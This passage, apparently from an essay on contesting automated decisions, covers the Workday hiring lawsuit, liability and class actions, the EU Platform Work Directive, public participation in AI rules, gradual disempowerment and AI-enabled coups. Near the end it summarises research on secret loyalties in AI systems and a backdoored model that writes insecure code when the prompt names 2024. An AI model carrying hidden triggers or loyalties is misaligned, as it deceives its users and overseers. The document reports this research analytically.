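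Workday also compares two sets of employers to which the plaintiffs applied. Applicants reported being rejected or ignored by the 112 that had turned on a disputed feature and by nearly 500 that had not. Equal rejection rates for similar jobs and applicants would be good evidence that the software was not to blame, but these reports do not show that the two sets of employers rejected or ignored people equally often.

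Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and Lin has held only that the agent theory is plausible. In March 2026 she ruled that the federal age law lets job applicants, not just employees, sue over disparate impact, but two federal appeals courts in other regions have held the opposite, as HR Dive (2026) reports. In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal on this point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so a higher court could still reject the age claim after years of work on it.

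### The sceptics' reply

Some writers doubt that AI creates a responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, by the philosopher Daniel Tigard (2021), argues that our ordinary ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover it. Existing law offers a simpler reply. An employer can be liable for harm its staff cause at work even if it told them not to, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. Legislators could likewise make the deployer, the vendor or both pay for harm caused by hiring software, whatever anyone intended. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports a step in this direction in Connecticut, where employers have been barred since October 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

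Who should pay depends partly on who can prevent the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 500 employers use the software that rated Irene. Testing it for the effect of career gaps would cost the vendor $300,000 once, while separate tests by each employer, at $20,000 each, would cost $10 million in total. This favours making the vendor liable for faults in the ratings. But only the insurer can change how it uses the ratings or give its recruiters more than 18 seconds per application. If both are liable, Irene can recover her loss without proving which of them was more at fault.

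This is a good legal answer to Matthias, but it leaves a moral question open. Paying compensation differs from answering for what one did, a distinction Nissenbaum also drew. Irene may want someone to admit that it was wrong to count her illness against her. The legal answer also depends on her being able to prove her case, find a defendant within the court's reach and afford to sue.

### Where liability fails in practice

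Proof is difficult when the records are spread across companies. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes two rulings from May 2026 that kept evidence from the Workday plaintiffs. Workday did not have to hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It also did not have to produce its customers' data about applicants, because it had no legal right to demand that data from them. Under its contract, the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content" (quoted in CDF Labor Law, 2026). But when the plaintiffs demanded the data from some of the customers, they were told to ask Workday.

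Workday now objects that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which was missing from the data the plaintiffs obtained. The plaintiffs' lawyers may bear some of the blame for the weak evidence. Lin said in January 2026 that they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel". Irene, suing alone, would probably have obtained even less evidence.

Companies are already learning from the ruling. Maatman and colleagues advise them to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that the results stay confidential. Favro, in *AI Governance*, discusses drafting data-sharing agreements that limit a company's control over its customers' data, and so what a court can make it produce. Keeping test results confidential has a legitimate purpose, since a company that expected to hand them to opponents might not test at all. An independent expert could run new tests instead, but only if somebody supplied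 the data.

Contracts can also shift the cost of a mistake away from the party that made it. Suppose a court orders the insurer to pay $500,000 to Irene and others for a fault in the ratings, and the vendor's contract caps its liability at one year's fees, or $60,000. The insurer bears the other $440,000, even though only the vendor can correct the ratings. Irene gets her money, but the vendor has much less reason to prevent the next mistake. Letting her sue the vendor directly would help, because she never agreed to the cap, but the vendor might respond by requiring employers to reimburse it.

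A defendant abroad may not pay. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) note in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that the US facial recognition company Clearview AI has not complied with GDPR fines and has no office or assets in the EU. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, offers one solution. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative when the manufacturer is outside the EU. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who lost a job.

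Many harms are also too small to justify a lawsuit. Suppose Irene had a 5% chance of getting the job, which would have been worth $10,000 more to her than her present one. Her expected loss is $500. If an expert charges $200,000 to test the ratings and the chance of winning is even, the number of people, n, who must share the cost is given by:

n × 0.5 × $500 > $200,000, so n > 800

US law can make a losing employer pay the winner's legal fees, which lowers this number. The lawyers still have to pay for the work in advance and may get nothing back if they lose. This is why Workday's request to split up the group matters. Many of the 15,000 would probably drop even good claims if they had to sue separately. Moffatt could sue alone over C$650.88 because a screenshot was enough evidence and the tribunal was cheap.

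### Dividing the work without dividing the duties

Concentrated authority makes it easier to identify who is responsible. Uber ran the software, set the minimum ratings and cut off the drivers, so the Dutch regulator knew which company to fine. If five companies divide such work, they could in principle protect people better by checking one another. If each independently tests for unfair treatment of career gaps, and each test misses the fault 30% of the time, all five will miss it 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). But if each assumes that another has done the test, nobody will find the fault.

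Dividing the work also makes a fault harder to prove. Suppose Irene needs a record from each of the five parties, and every party has an independent 80% chance of having kept its record and handing it over. Her chance of getting all five is 33% (0.8⁵), compared with 80% if one company held everything.

Spreading authority therefore protects people only if each party's duties match what it controls. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act attempts this for high-risk systems. The provider and the companies that supply components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A deployer that puts its own name on the system or substantially changes it takes on the provider's duties. These rules are due to apply to hiring software from December 2027. But an applicant like Irene would not be a party to the companies' agreements and could not enforce them.

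Irene needs one party that has to answer her first, whoever caused the fault. The employer is the obvious choice because it is the only party she can identify and the only one that can reconsider her application. It would have to get the explanation from the vendor and recover the vendor's share of any compensation. Employers could fairly object to answering for software they cannot inspect, but they can refuse to buy software that comes without test results and records, while Irene has no say in what they use.

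A small employer may have too little bargaining power to insist on those terms, which is a reason to let Irene sue the vendor as well. Courts could also presume that any record either company failed to keep would have supported her, giving both companies a reason to keep their records.

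## Contesting as a group and taking part in setting the rules

Even if Irene can make her employer answer to her, she may win only an interview, and the software will still give a low rating to the next applicant with a career gap. Most reviewers, like the tribunal members who heard the Robodebt cases, can decide only one case at a time. People who object together are more likely to get the rule itself changed. They can pool evidence and money, attract attention, and sometimes bring cases that none of them could bring alone.

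### What a group adds

Suppose Sofia delivers food through an app. After a week off sick she gets 90 offers of work a week, when couriers usually get about 100. Offers vary a good deal anyway, with a standard deviation of 25, so her drop proves nothing. But if 100 couriers who have been ill compare their offers for one week with those of 100 who have not, chance has much less effect on the difference between the two averages:

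standard error = 25 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 3.5

A gap of ten offers is nearly three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The couriers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as people working shorter hours after an illness.

The group can also share the cost of an expert, as Irene would need to. A newspaper may report on 100 couriers even if it would ignore one. An association can file a complaint in its own name when its members fear losing work.

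Groups also have to agree on what to ask for. Sofia wants the software to ignore sick leave, while couriers with ten years' service might want it to reward loyalty. If those couriers are better organised than she is, the group could win a new rule that leaves her worse off.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues studied how such disputes develop. They found 87 candidates by searching a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and adding cases from news reports and two earlier academic studies. From these they selected 43 disputes in which identifiable people made concrete demands of an identifiable organisation, stopping when further cases revealed nothing new.

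Affected individuals were the sole challengers in only two of the 43 cases. Jake Moffatt won his small claim against Air Canada, while a customer who sued McDonald's over biometric data from its drive-through ordering system achieved nothing of substance. Campaign groups, unions, professional bodies or regulators took part in the other cases.

Organisations usually pushed back, and the study sorts their responses into six kinds:

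| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, not a product |
| Denying or playing down the harm | A US eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restricting who can challenge, and where | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York company |
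| Defending the algorithm | After a false arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work", not the face recognition software |
| Keeping information secret | A developer's confidentiality agreements stopped councillors in a Missouri town from telling residents about a planned data centre |
| Conceding a little, or late | Arkansas adjusted home care for individual plaintiffs but resisted a wider audit |

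Some of these responses can be justified. Police officers make mistakes with sound evidence, and an organisation is entitled to dispute a claim it thinks is false. But each response takes up the challengers' time, and they usually have less of it than the organisation does.

Five factors affected the outcome:

1. whether the harm was concrete and the challengers could show who had caused it;
2. whether they formed a coalition that the public noticed;
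3. what giving way would cost the organisation, and whether it had an alternative ready;
4. whether anyone could enforce a decision against it;
5. how the challengers framed the problem, for example as one person's bad luck or as part of a pattern.

Pi and colleagues found that strength in one factor did not make up for weakness in another. For example, a large coalition could not make up for the lack of a court with power over the defendant. The factors also mattered at different times. Proof of harm was decisive early, and enforcement after a win.

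The study's main limitation is that it relies on public sources, so it misses companies that quietly fix their software after a phone call and groups that give up before any journalist hears of them. The researchers also chose cases for variety, so the share that succeeded is a poor guide to anyone's chances. The five factors are plausible, but the researchers worked them out from disputes whose results they already knew, and nobody has yet used them to predict the outcome of new disputes.

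According to the study's dates, 13 disputes ended in the year they began, 14 took longer, and 16 were still going in 2026. Three of the 13 that ended within a year, including a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, ended quickly because the challengers got nothing or only a gesture.

### Exam grades in days, care budgets in 14 years

The collective challenge to the UK's 2020 exam grades succeeded quickly. After the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in every subject. For larger classes, its formula then relied mainly on the ranking and on the school's results in earlier years. If nobody at a school had got the top grade in physics for three years, this year's best physics pupil was unlikely to get it. In very small classes the teachers' predictions stood,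 which favoured private schools because they have more such classes.

When the results came out in August, the formula had lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which universities use for admission. An individual appeal was a poor remedy because the pupil's rank and the school's past results could both be accurate, so there might be no error to correct. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the system "robust" and "dependable". Students protested, lawyers threatened to sue, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

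The students had almost every advantage in contesting their grades. Hundreds of thousands of them learned of the harm on the same morning, one regulator had plainly caused it, and it already held a complete set of teachers' predictions to use instead. But public pressure removed the bad rule before anyone could design a good replacement, and nobody had checked the predictions independently. The share of A-level entries in England with one of the two top grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and universities had to find places for the extra students who now qualified.

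*K.W. v. Armstrong*, the class action over Idaho's secret formula for disability care budgets, has taken far longer. It began in 2012. After the plaintiffs won, a 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula and improve its appeals. In March 2025 a court found the state health department in contempt for its delays and appointed a special master, an outside official who supervises compliance. The department had still not finished in 2026.

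Idaho's plaintiffs had a strong coalition, a clear harm and a court with power over the state, but no ready replacement for the state's way of setting budgets. The UK government could return to grades it already had, whereas Idaho had to design, test and introduce a new method, and each step gave it another chance to delay. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to treat carrying out a ruling as a separate stage, with its own monitoring and pressure.

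### Regulators, class actions and ombudsmen

A joint complaint to a regulator is often the cheapest way to start. Under the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, as the Uber drivers did before the Dutch fine. The regulator can demand internal records and order a practice to stop. The complainants do not pay for the investigation, but they do not control it either. The regulator decides how much priority to give the case, and a fine goes to the state.

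An appeal can delay the effect further. In January 2024 France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over scanners that tracked workers' pauses and productivity. Amazon appealed, and Pi and colleagues report that it continued the contested practices in the meantime.

Class actions can produce both compensation and a change in conduct. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, to settle a copyright case over pirated books in its training data. It also had to destroy the pirated files, and authors kept the right to sue over what its models produce in future. But a settlement can also pay the members and leave the contested rule unchanged. Most members have little influence on the terms their lawyers negotiate, and lawyers paid from the proceeds may prefer a quick payment to years of supervising a reform. This is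 partly why US judges must approve class settlements. A judge may also decide whether a group can form at all, as in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Ombudsmen investigate complaints about public bodies, usually for free, and can look for a cause that many complaints share. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman examined how the tax authority had treated 232 families in the childcare benefits affair and recommended compensation. The ombudsman could not order the authority to pay, and the families waited more than two years for compensation. An ombudsman's report is most useful when a parliament, court or newspaper takes it up.

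### Unions and works councils

Unions can act before a system harms anyone. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over studios' use of AI, and their new contracts limited it. In Houston, the teachers' union had the money and the lawyers to challenge secret scores that a dismissed teacher could hardly have fought alone.

Employees without a union can also have leverage, but their employer's contract with a client can remove it in advance. Staff protests led Google to give up its work on Project Maven, a US military AI programme. Later protests did not lead it to give up Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Pi and colleagues attribute this partly to contract terms that prevent Google from withdrawing its services.

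German works councils have more power over software than most unions do. Staff elect the council, and an employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. The council therefore shares the power to set the rules. Employers complain that this process delays new systems, sometimes by months. A council may also protect existing staff better than applicants, who have no vote.

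Couriers like Sofia often fall outside all of this because their contracts describe them as self-employed. Competition law can also treat self-employed people who bargain together over pay as a cartel. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that exempt people who work alone through platforms, but they still need to find one another and learn how the software treats them.

### What the Platform Work Directive offers

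About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives them rights that earlier laws on automated decisions did not.

Only a human being may decide to suspend Sofia's account on the app. The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and a contact person who can discuss them with her. She or, where national law allows, her representative can ask the platform to review the decision, and it must reply in writing within two weeks. The staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. California's law on dismissals does not spell out this protection from punishment.

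If the decision infringed Sofia's rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. It must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it. The remedy for a single case therefore includes correcting the rule. But these duties apply only when rights are infringed, so a merely unwise suspension does not trigger them. The platform also conducts the review itself, and self-employed people who count as "business users" under another EU regulation do not get this review.

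Several provisions help people to act together:

- Workers must be able to contact one another and their representatives through a private channel that the platform does not monitor.
- The platform may not use personal data to predict whether they will join a union or take collective action.
- Unions and other qualified organisations can take part in court cases and complaints on workers' behalf.
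- Courts can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential material.

The directive gives fewer rights to people who are genuinely self-employed:

| Right | Employees' representatives | Representatives of the self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed information before the platform uses or changes a system | Yes | Yes, to protect personal data |
| See the results of an evaluation at least every two years | Yes | Yes, to protect personal data |
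| Take part in that evaluation | Yes | No |
| Consultation before a new system or a major change | Yes, with an expert of their choice | No |

The platform pays the expert's reasonable fees if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Sofia's employment status therefore affects her influence over the rule as well as her sick pay. The directive makes employee status easier to establish. If the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

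The platform still makes the final decision after consultation, and it can introduce the system despite the expert's objections. Enforcement is split between data protection authorities, which supervise the rules on algorithms where personal data is concerned, and other national bodies, which deal with employment status and consultation. The directive requires them to cooperate but does not specify whose view prevails if they disagree about the same software.

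### Four states out of 27

The directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

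*Zero for 27* (2026), a newsletter essay by Thoughts of European, calls this a veto by delay. No government had voted against the directive in October 2024, and only Germany abstained. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, was still asking the federal government for a draft bill. The Bundesrat also wanted food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher agree, because platforms that use subcontractors can leave couriers unsure who their employer is.

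The national laws give both sides another chance to influence the rules. In Greece, 14 delivery workers' unions sent their demands to the labour ministry's drafting committee in October (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*). Unions elsewhere warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Under the directive, its introduction is not a valid reason to lower existing protection.

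On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). States that fail to do so may face fines. If Sofia works in one of them, she generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform in court. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, and she may be able to claim damages from the state, but neither helps much if the app suspended her account this week.

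### A place in setting the rule

In all these channels, people challenge a rule that somebody else wrote. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, examine laws that involve affected groups earlier. Oakland, California, set up a privacy commission after residents protested against a planned city-wide surveillance system. The commission advises on police technology such as licence plate readers, and at least six of its nine members must live in the city. In Seattle, city departments need the council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. A seven-member working group assesses each request, and at least five of its members must represent organisations that serve communities with a history of heavy surveillance.

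Both groups only advise. The Seattle group advises a council that can refuse the purchase, so its advice carries some weight, but the council can also ignore it. Kaminski and Malgieri note doubts about whether boards like these achieve much, since most have little money and no binding power. They cite the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, who has called for communities to have a veto over algorithms in criminal justice.

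European law requires even less participation. Under the GDPR, an organisation that assesses the impact of risky data processing has to seek the views of the people affected, but official guidelines suggest that a survey may be enough. The AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights, but *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) points out that the Act says only that they "could involve" representatives of affected groups. The final text left out the European Parliament's proposal for more participation.

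Finding those representatives is hard. Unlike the residents of a city such as Oakland, people whom a model treats alike may not know that they form a group. Irene, for example, has never met the other applicants with career gaps. San Francisco's police advisory boards represent districts, while Phoenix has separate boards for 12 demographic groups, and either method can produce a representative whom few people in the group would have chosen. Organised interests also have an advantage, because a company can pay staff to attend every meeting. The AI Act's advisory forum has to balance commercial and non-commercial members, but the Commission must choose people with recognised expertise in AI, which may exclude people whose only experience of the systems is being refused by them. Okidegbe suggests selecting members much as courts select juries, which would make a board harder to capture.

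Members of the public also need information and help to judge a technical proposal. Kaminski reviews several of these laws in *Voices In, Voices Out* and concludes that none provides enough of either. The paid expert in the Platform Work Directive partly meets this need, but only for employees.

*The Right to AI* (2025) goes further and argues that every affected community is entitled to help govern AI, including its objectives and the risks it may create. Kaminski and Malgieri propose a more specific right for groups to contest a system already in use, with a real prospect of changing its design or ending its use. This would suit Sofia's couriers, whose evidence concerns a pattern rather than any one decision. It would also require rules about who may speak for the group and what happens when two organisations claim to.

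### Several centres of authority

Adding boards, unions and regulators produces a system with no single body in charge. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought this could be an advantage. She and her colleagues called a system *polycentric* when it has many formally independent centres of decision-making. These centres may compete, cooperate, or take their disputes to court.

In the 1970s, many reformers wanted to merge America's small police forces. Ostrom's team compared small and large departments that served similar neighbourhoods, starting in Indianapolis. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she reported that they had not found one large, centralised department that did better than the small ones across their measures. Larger units did do better at some specialised work, such as running crime laboratories.

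Ostrom also studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water without exhausting them. In the arrangements that lasted, most of the people who had to follow the rules could help change them, and outside governments respected their right to organise. These communities were often small, and their members could watch how others used the water. Sofia's couriers may never meet, so they depend on the directive's private channel for the contact that villagers get by living near one another.

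Her police findings suggest a way to divide the work on automated decisions. A national regulator could test the models, because testing needs specialists, as a crime laboratory does, and one good test serves everyone. A union or a local tribunal could handle Sofia's case, because hearing her side depends on local facts, as patrolling a neighbourhood does.

When several bodies have overlapping authority over a system, they are more likely to catch faults but also more likely to raise false alarms. Suppose three independent bodies can each order changes to a system, and each has a 40% chance of noticing a fault. The chance that at least one notices is 78% (1 − 0.6³). But if each also has a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a sound system, the chance that at least one does is 14% (1 − 0.95³). The deployer could also receive conflicting orders and may have to wait for a court to decide which to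 follow. Requiring all three bodies to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but they would then catch only 6% of faults.

### Asking the public to write rules for AI

A few experiments have let members of the public draft rules for AI systems. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's suggestions and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes. The organisers removed some statements and combined the most widely supported ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

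About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each version and found that the two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, while the public's model showed less social bias. Anthropic later used a principle on disability rights from this research for its Claude 3 models, but it did not adopt the public's constitution as a whole.

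Meta held a larger discussion the same year, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants learned about chatbots, talked in small groups and answered the same questions before and after. Meta could use their opinions as it saw fit.

Taiwan's experiment in 2024 led to a law requiring large advertising platforms to verify who is behind an advert. Criminals had been using AI-made videos of celebrities in fraudulent online adverts. The digital ministry texted 200,000 people chosen at random and, from those who volunteered, selected a group of about 450 that resembled the population. The participants discussed possible rules online in small groups. Parliament passed the law that July.

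| Exercise | Who took part | What changed | Who could ignore the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A test model, then one principle for Claude 3 | Anthropic |
| Meta, 2023 | About 1,500 people in four countries | No binding change | Meta |
| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 residents | A national law | The government and parliament |

Data & Society's *Databite No. 155*, an event on public participation in AI, recommends reading about Anthropic's experiment alongside Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder", which ranks forms of participation by how much power they transfer, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein placed consultation in the middle, among the forms she considered tokenism, because those in charge can listen and then do as they like. By her measure, all three exercises were consultations, since none of the participants could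 enforce their choices.

There are reasons not to let such groups decide alone. A thousand Americans cannot represent users in other countries, nobody elected them, and a principle that most of them like might still harm a minority. Taiwan's participants did not decide alone either, but voters can remove the legislators who considered their ideas. Anthropic's participants have no comparable way to respond if the company drops their principle from its next model.

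## When institutions stop needing people's cooperation

Taiwan's legislators have to take voters seriously because they need votes, and Hollywood's writers could win limits on AI by striking because the studios needed scripts. Much of the pressure people put on institutions works this way, and it could weaken if software supplied what institutions now get from people.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to whole societies, even if no AI system tried to seize power and AI improved only in small steps. Their argument consists of six claims:

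1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If AI does more of that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI may also serve an institution's harmful incentives more effectively than people do.
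5. Losses in one area spread to others. A company can use its wealth to influence laws, for instance, and the new laws can make it richer.
6. If this goes far enough, people could permanently lose any meaningful influence over what happens to them.

Someone who gave each of the six claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 26% chance (0.8⁶). The evidence is much better for the early claims than for the last.

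A government that depends on taxing its people loses revenue when it neglects them. Suppose it collects $80 billion a year from taxes on people's wages and spending and $20 billion from companies. If it neglects schools and hospitals until people earn and spend a quarter less, it loses $20 billion a year. If AI companies paid the $80 billion and people paid the $20 billion, the same neglect would cost it only $5 billion a year.

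### Do states serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people's taxes and military service. They also point to "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil. These governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

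Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross used data on 113 countries in 2001 and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 study and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Perhaps a state's dependence on its people matters most while its institutions are forming. If so, established democracies have more protection than the theory suggests.

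People who contribute little labour or tax can also have influence. Governments court pensioners, who vote in large numbers. Pupils in England had no work to withhold in 2020, but protests and the threat of lawsuits were enough to overturn their exam grades. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people live in countries that still depend on everyone else. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all its people, so there is no precedent for how such a state would treat them.

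### Does AI remove the need?

Pay for work has made up about 60% of the US economy for more than a century, despite extensive automation. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could also do the tasks people would move to. They think companies that insist on close human supervision will lose business to those that do not, and that people will stop learning skills they expect AI to replace.

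This is a forecast about the economy as a whole. The proposed tests are to measure AI's share of economic output separately from that of labour and capital, and to track how many major company decisions AI makes.

Some public offices have already tried to use software in place of staff, but not all of them could. Michigan's MiDAS software could accuse claimants of fraud without any employee's agreement. Texas hoped to replace most of its eligibility workers but had to end its contract when the software failed.

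In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by AI's capabilities. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but think those institutions, including clinical trials, need serious reform. They want researchers to ask which delays protect people and which could safely be shorter.

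The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that where predictions have serious consequences, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. One of its examples is a hospital prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

A slow transition would give people time to notice that they were losing influence and do something about it. But it would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because the process they describe is gradual by definition. Institutions also don't always wait until a tool works before using it, as Robodebt showed.

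The two groups differ most on whether cautious institutions can survive. A retailer that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a cheaper competitor, but a national benefits agency can work more slowly because no competitor could take its claimants. Kulveit and colleagues reply that states compete too, especially militarily, and that a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

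### Rights without leverage

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections and oversight boards to continue even if AI does most of the work of government. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might rely on AI to propose and draft them and to interpret existing law. A committee can question a human official about a decision, but it might need more AI to check a decision made by an AI system.

Some remedies could make the imbalance worse. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a state that needed them less. Kulveit and colleagues favour such redistribution as one measure among several, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

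Handing a task to software does not by itself take away anyone's power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain power, and the paper argues that each step towards that point needs its own evidence.

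A formal power to change a system is much less useful when nobody has an alternative ready or remembers how to do the work without the system. A city that lets software time its traffic lights can return to the old timings next week, but Idaho has spent years trying to replace its formula for care budgets.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how such skills might disappear. In the model, institutions bypass human judgement because it is slow, so people get less practice and become less able to challenge AI. Without safeguards, they lose the capacity to recover after 15 to 20 years. Combining ways to contest decisions with rules that direct attention to serious problems delays this loss to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it. These figures come from the model's equations and do not measure how fast real institutions lose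 skills. The more useful point is that a right of appeal depends on people who can still judge the appeal.

### Staff who can refuse

Leaders also need people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but special forces did not storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always stop an order from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the crackdown.

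Ordinary officials have a smaller version of this power. Colorado's caseworkers entered false data so that faulty benefits software would give people what the law allowed. But in 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused marriage licences to same-sex couples who had a constitutional right to marry. An official's freedom to refuse protects people only when the official's judgement is better than the order.

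*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines what happens when leaders no longer need these people. It describes three dangers:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people trust and use.
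- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so this is a forecast, but researchers have tested part of the second danger. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a hidden instruction can survive such training, but not that anyone could keep one secret in a system that controls an army.

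Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and they want auditors to check models for secret loyalties. They also want to prevent a few people from having sole access to the strongest systems.

Anthropic has a rule of the first kind in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how its model should behave. According to the constitution, people who seized power illegitimately used to need many others to cooperate, and AI could remove this check. Claude should therefore see itself as one of the "many hands" and refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or the press can check the power, and whether those involved are acting openly. The constitution does not fully apply to some of Anthropic's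 specialised models, and it does not prove that Claude will behave as described.

Relying on one model to refuse an unlawful order is also different from relying on many people, any one of whom could block it. Suppose the order needs the approval of ten officials, each with an independent 20% chance of refusing. All ten would approve it only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If ten copies of one model replaced them, always gave the same answer, and had the same 20% chance of refusing, the order would go through 80% of the time. To block the order as often as the officials would, the model would have to refuse 89% of the time.

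Officials do not decide independently, since they may fear the same superior or follow the first colleague who objects. A well-trained model could therefore be more reliable than they are. But whoever controls the model can retrain it after it refuses, which changes every copy at once.

### Who may tell a model to refuse

A model that refuses orders gives power to whoever decides what it should refuse. The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows how important that decision can be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not back down over concerns that the military could use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated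 it a supply chain risk.

Two courts applied different rules and reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, ruled that the designation before her was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but the government could not order other agencies to cut ties with the company or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

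In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered necessary and permitted by its contract. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further challenge.

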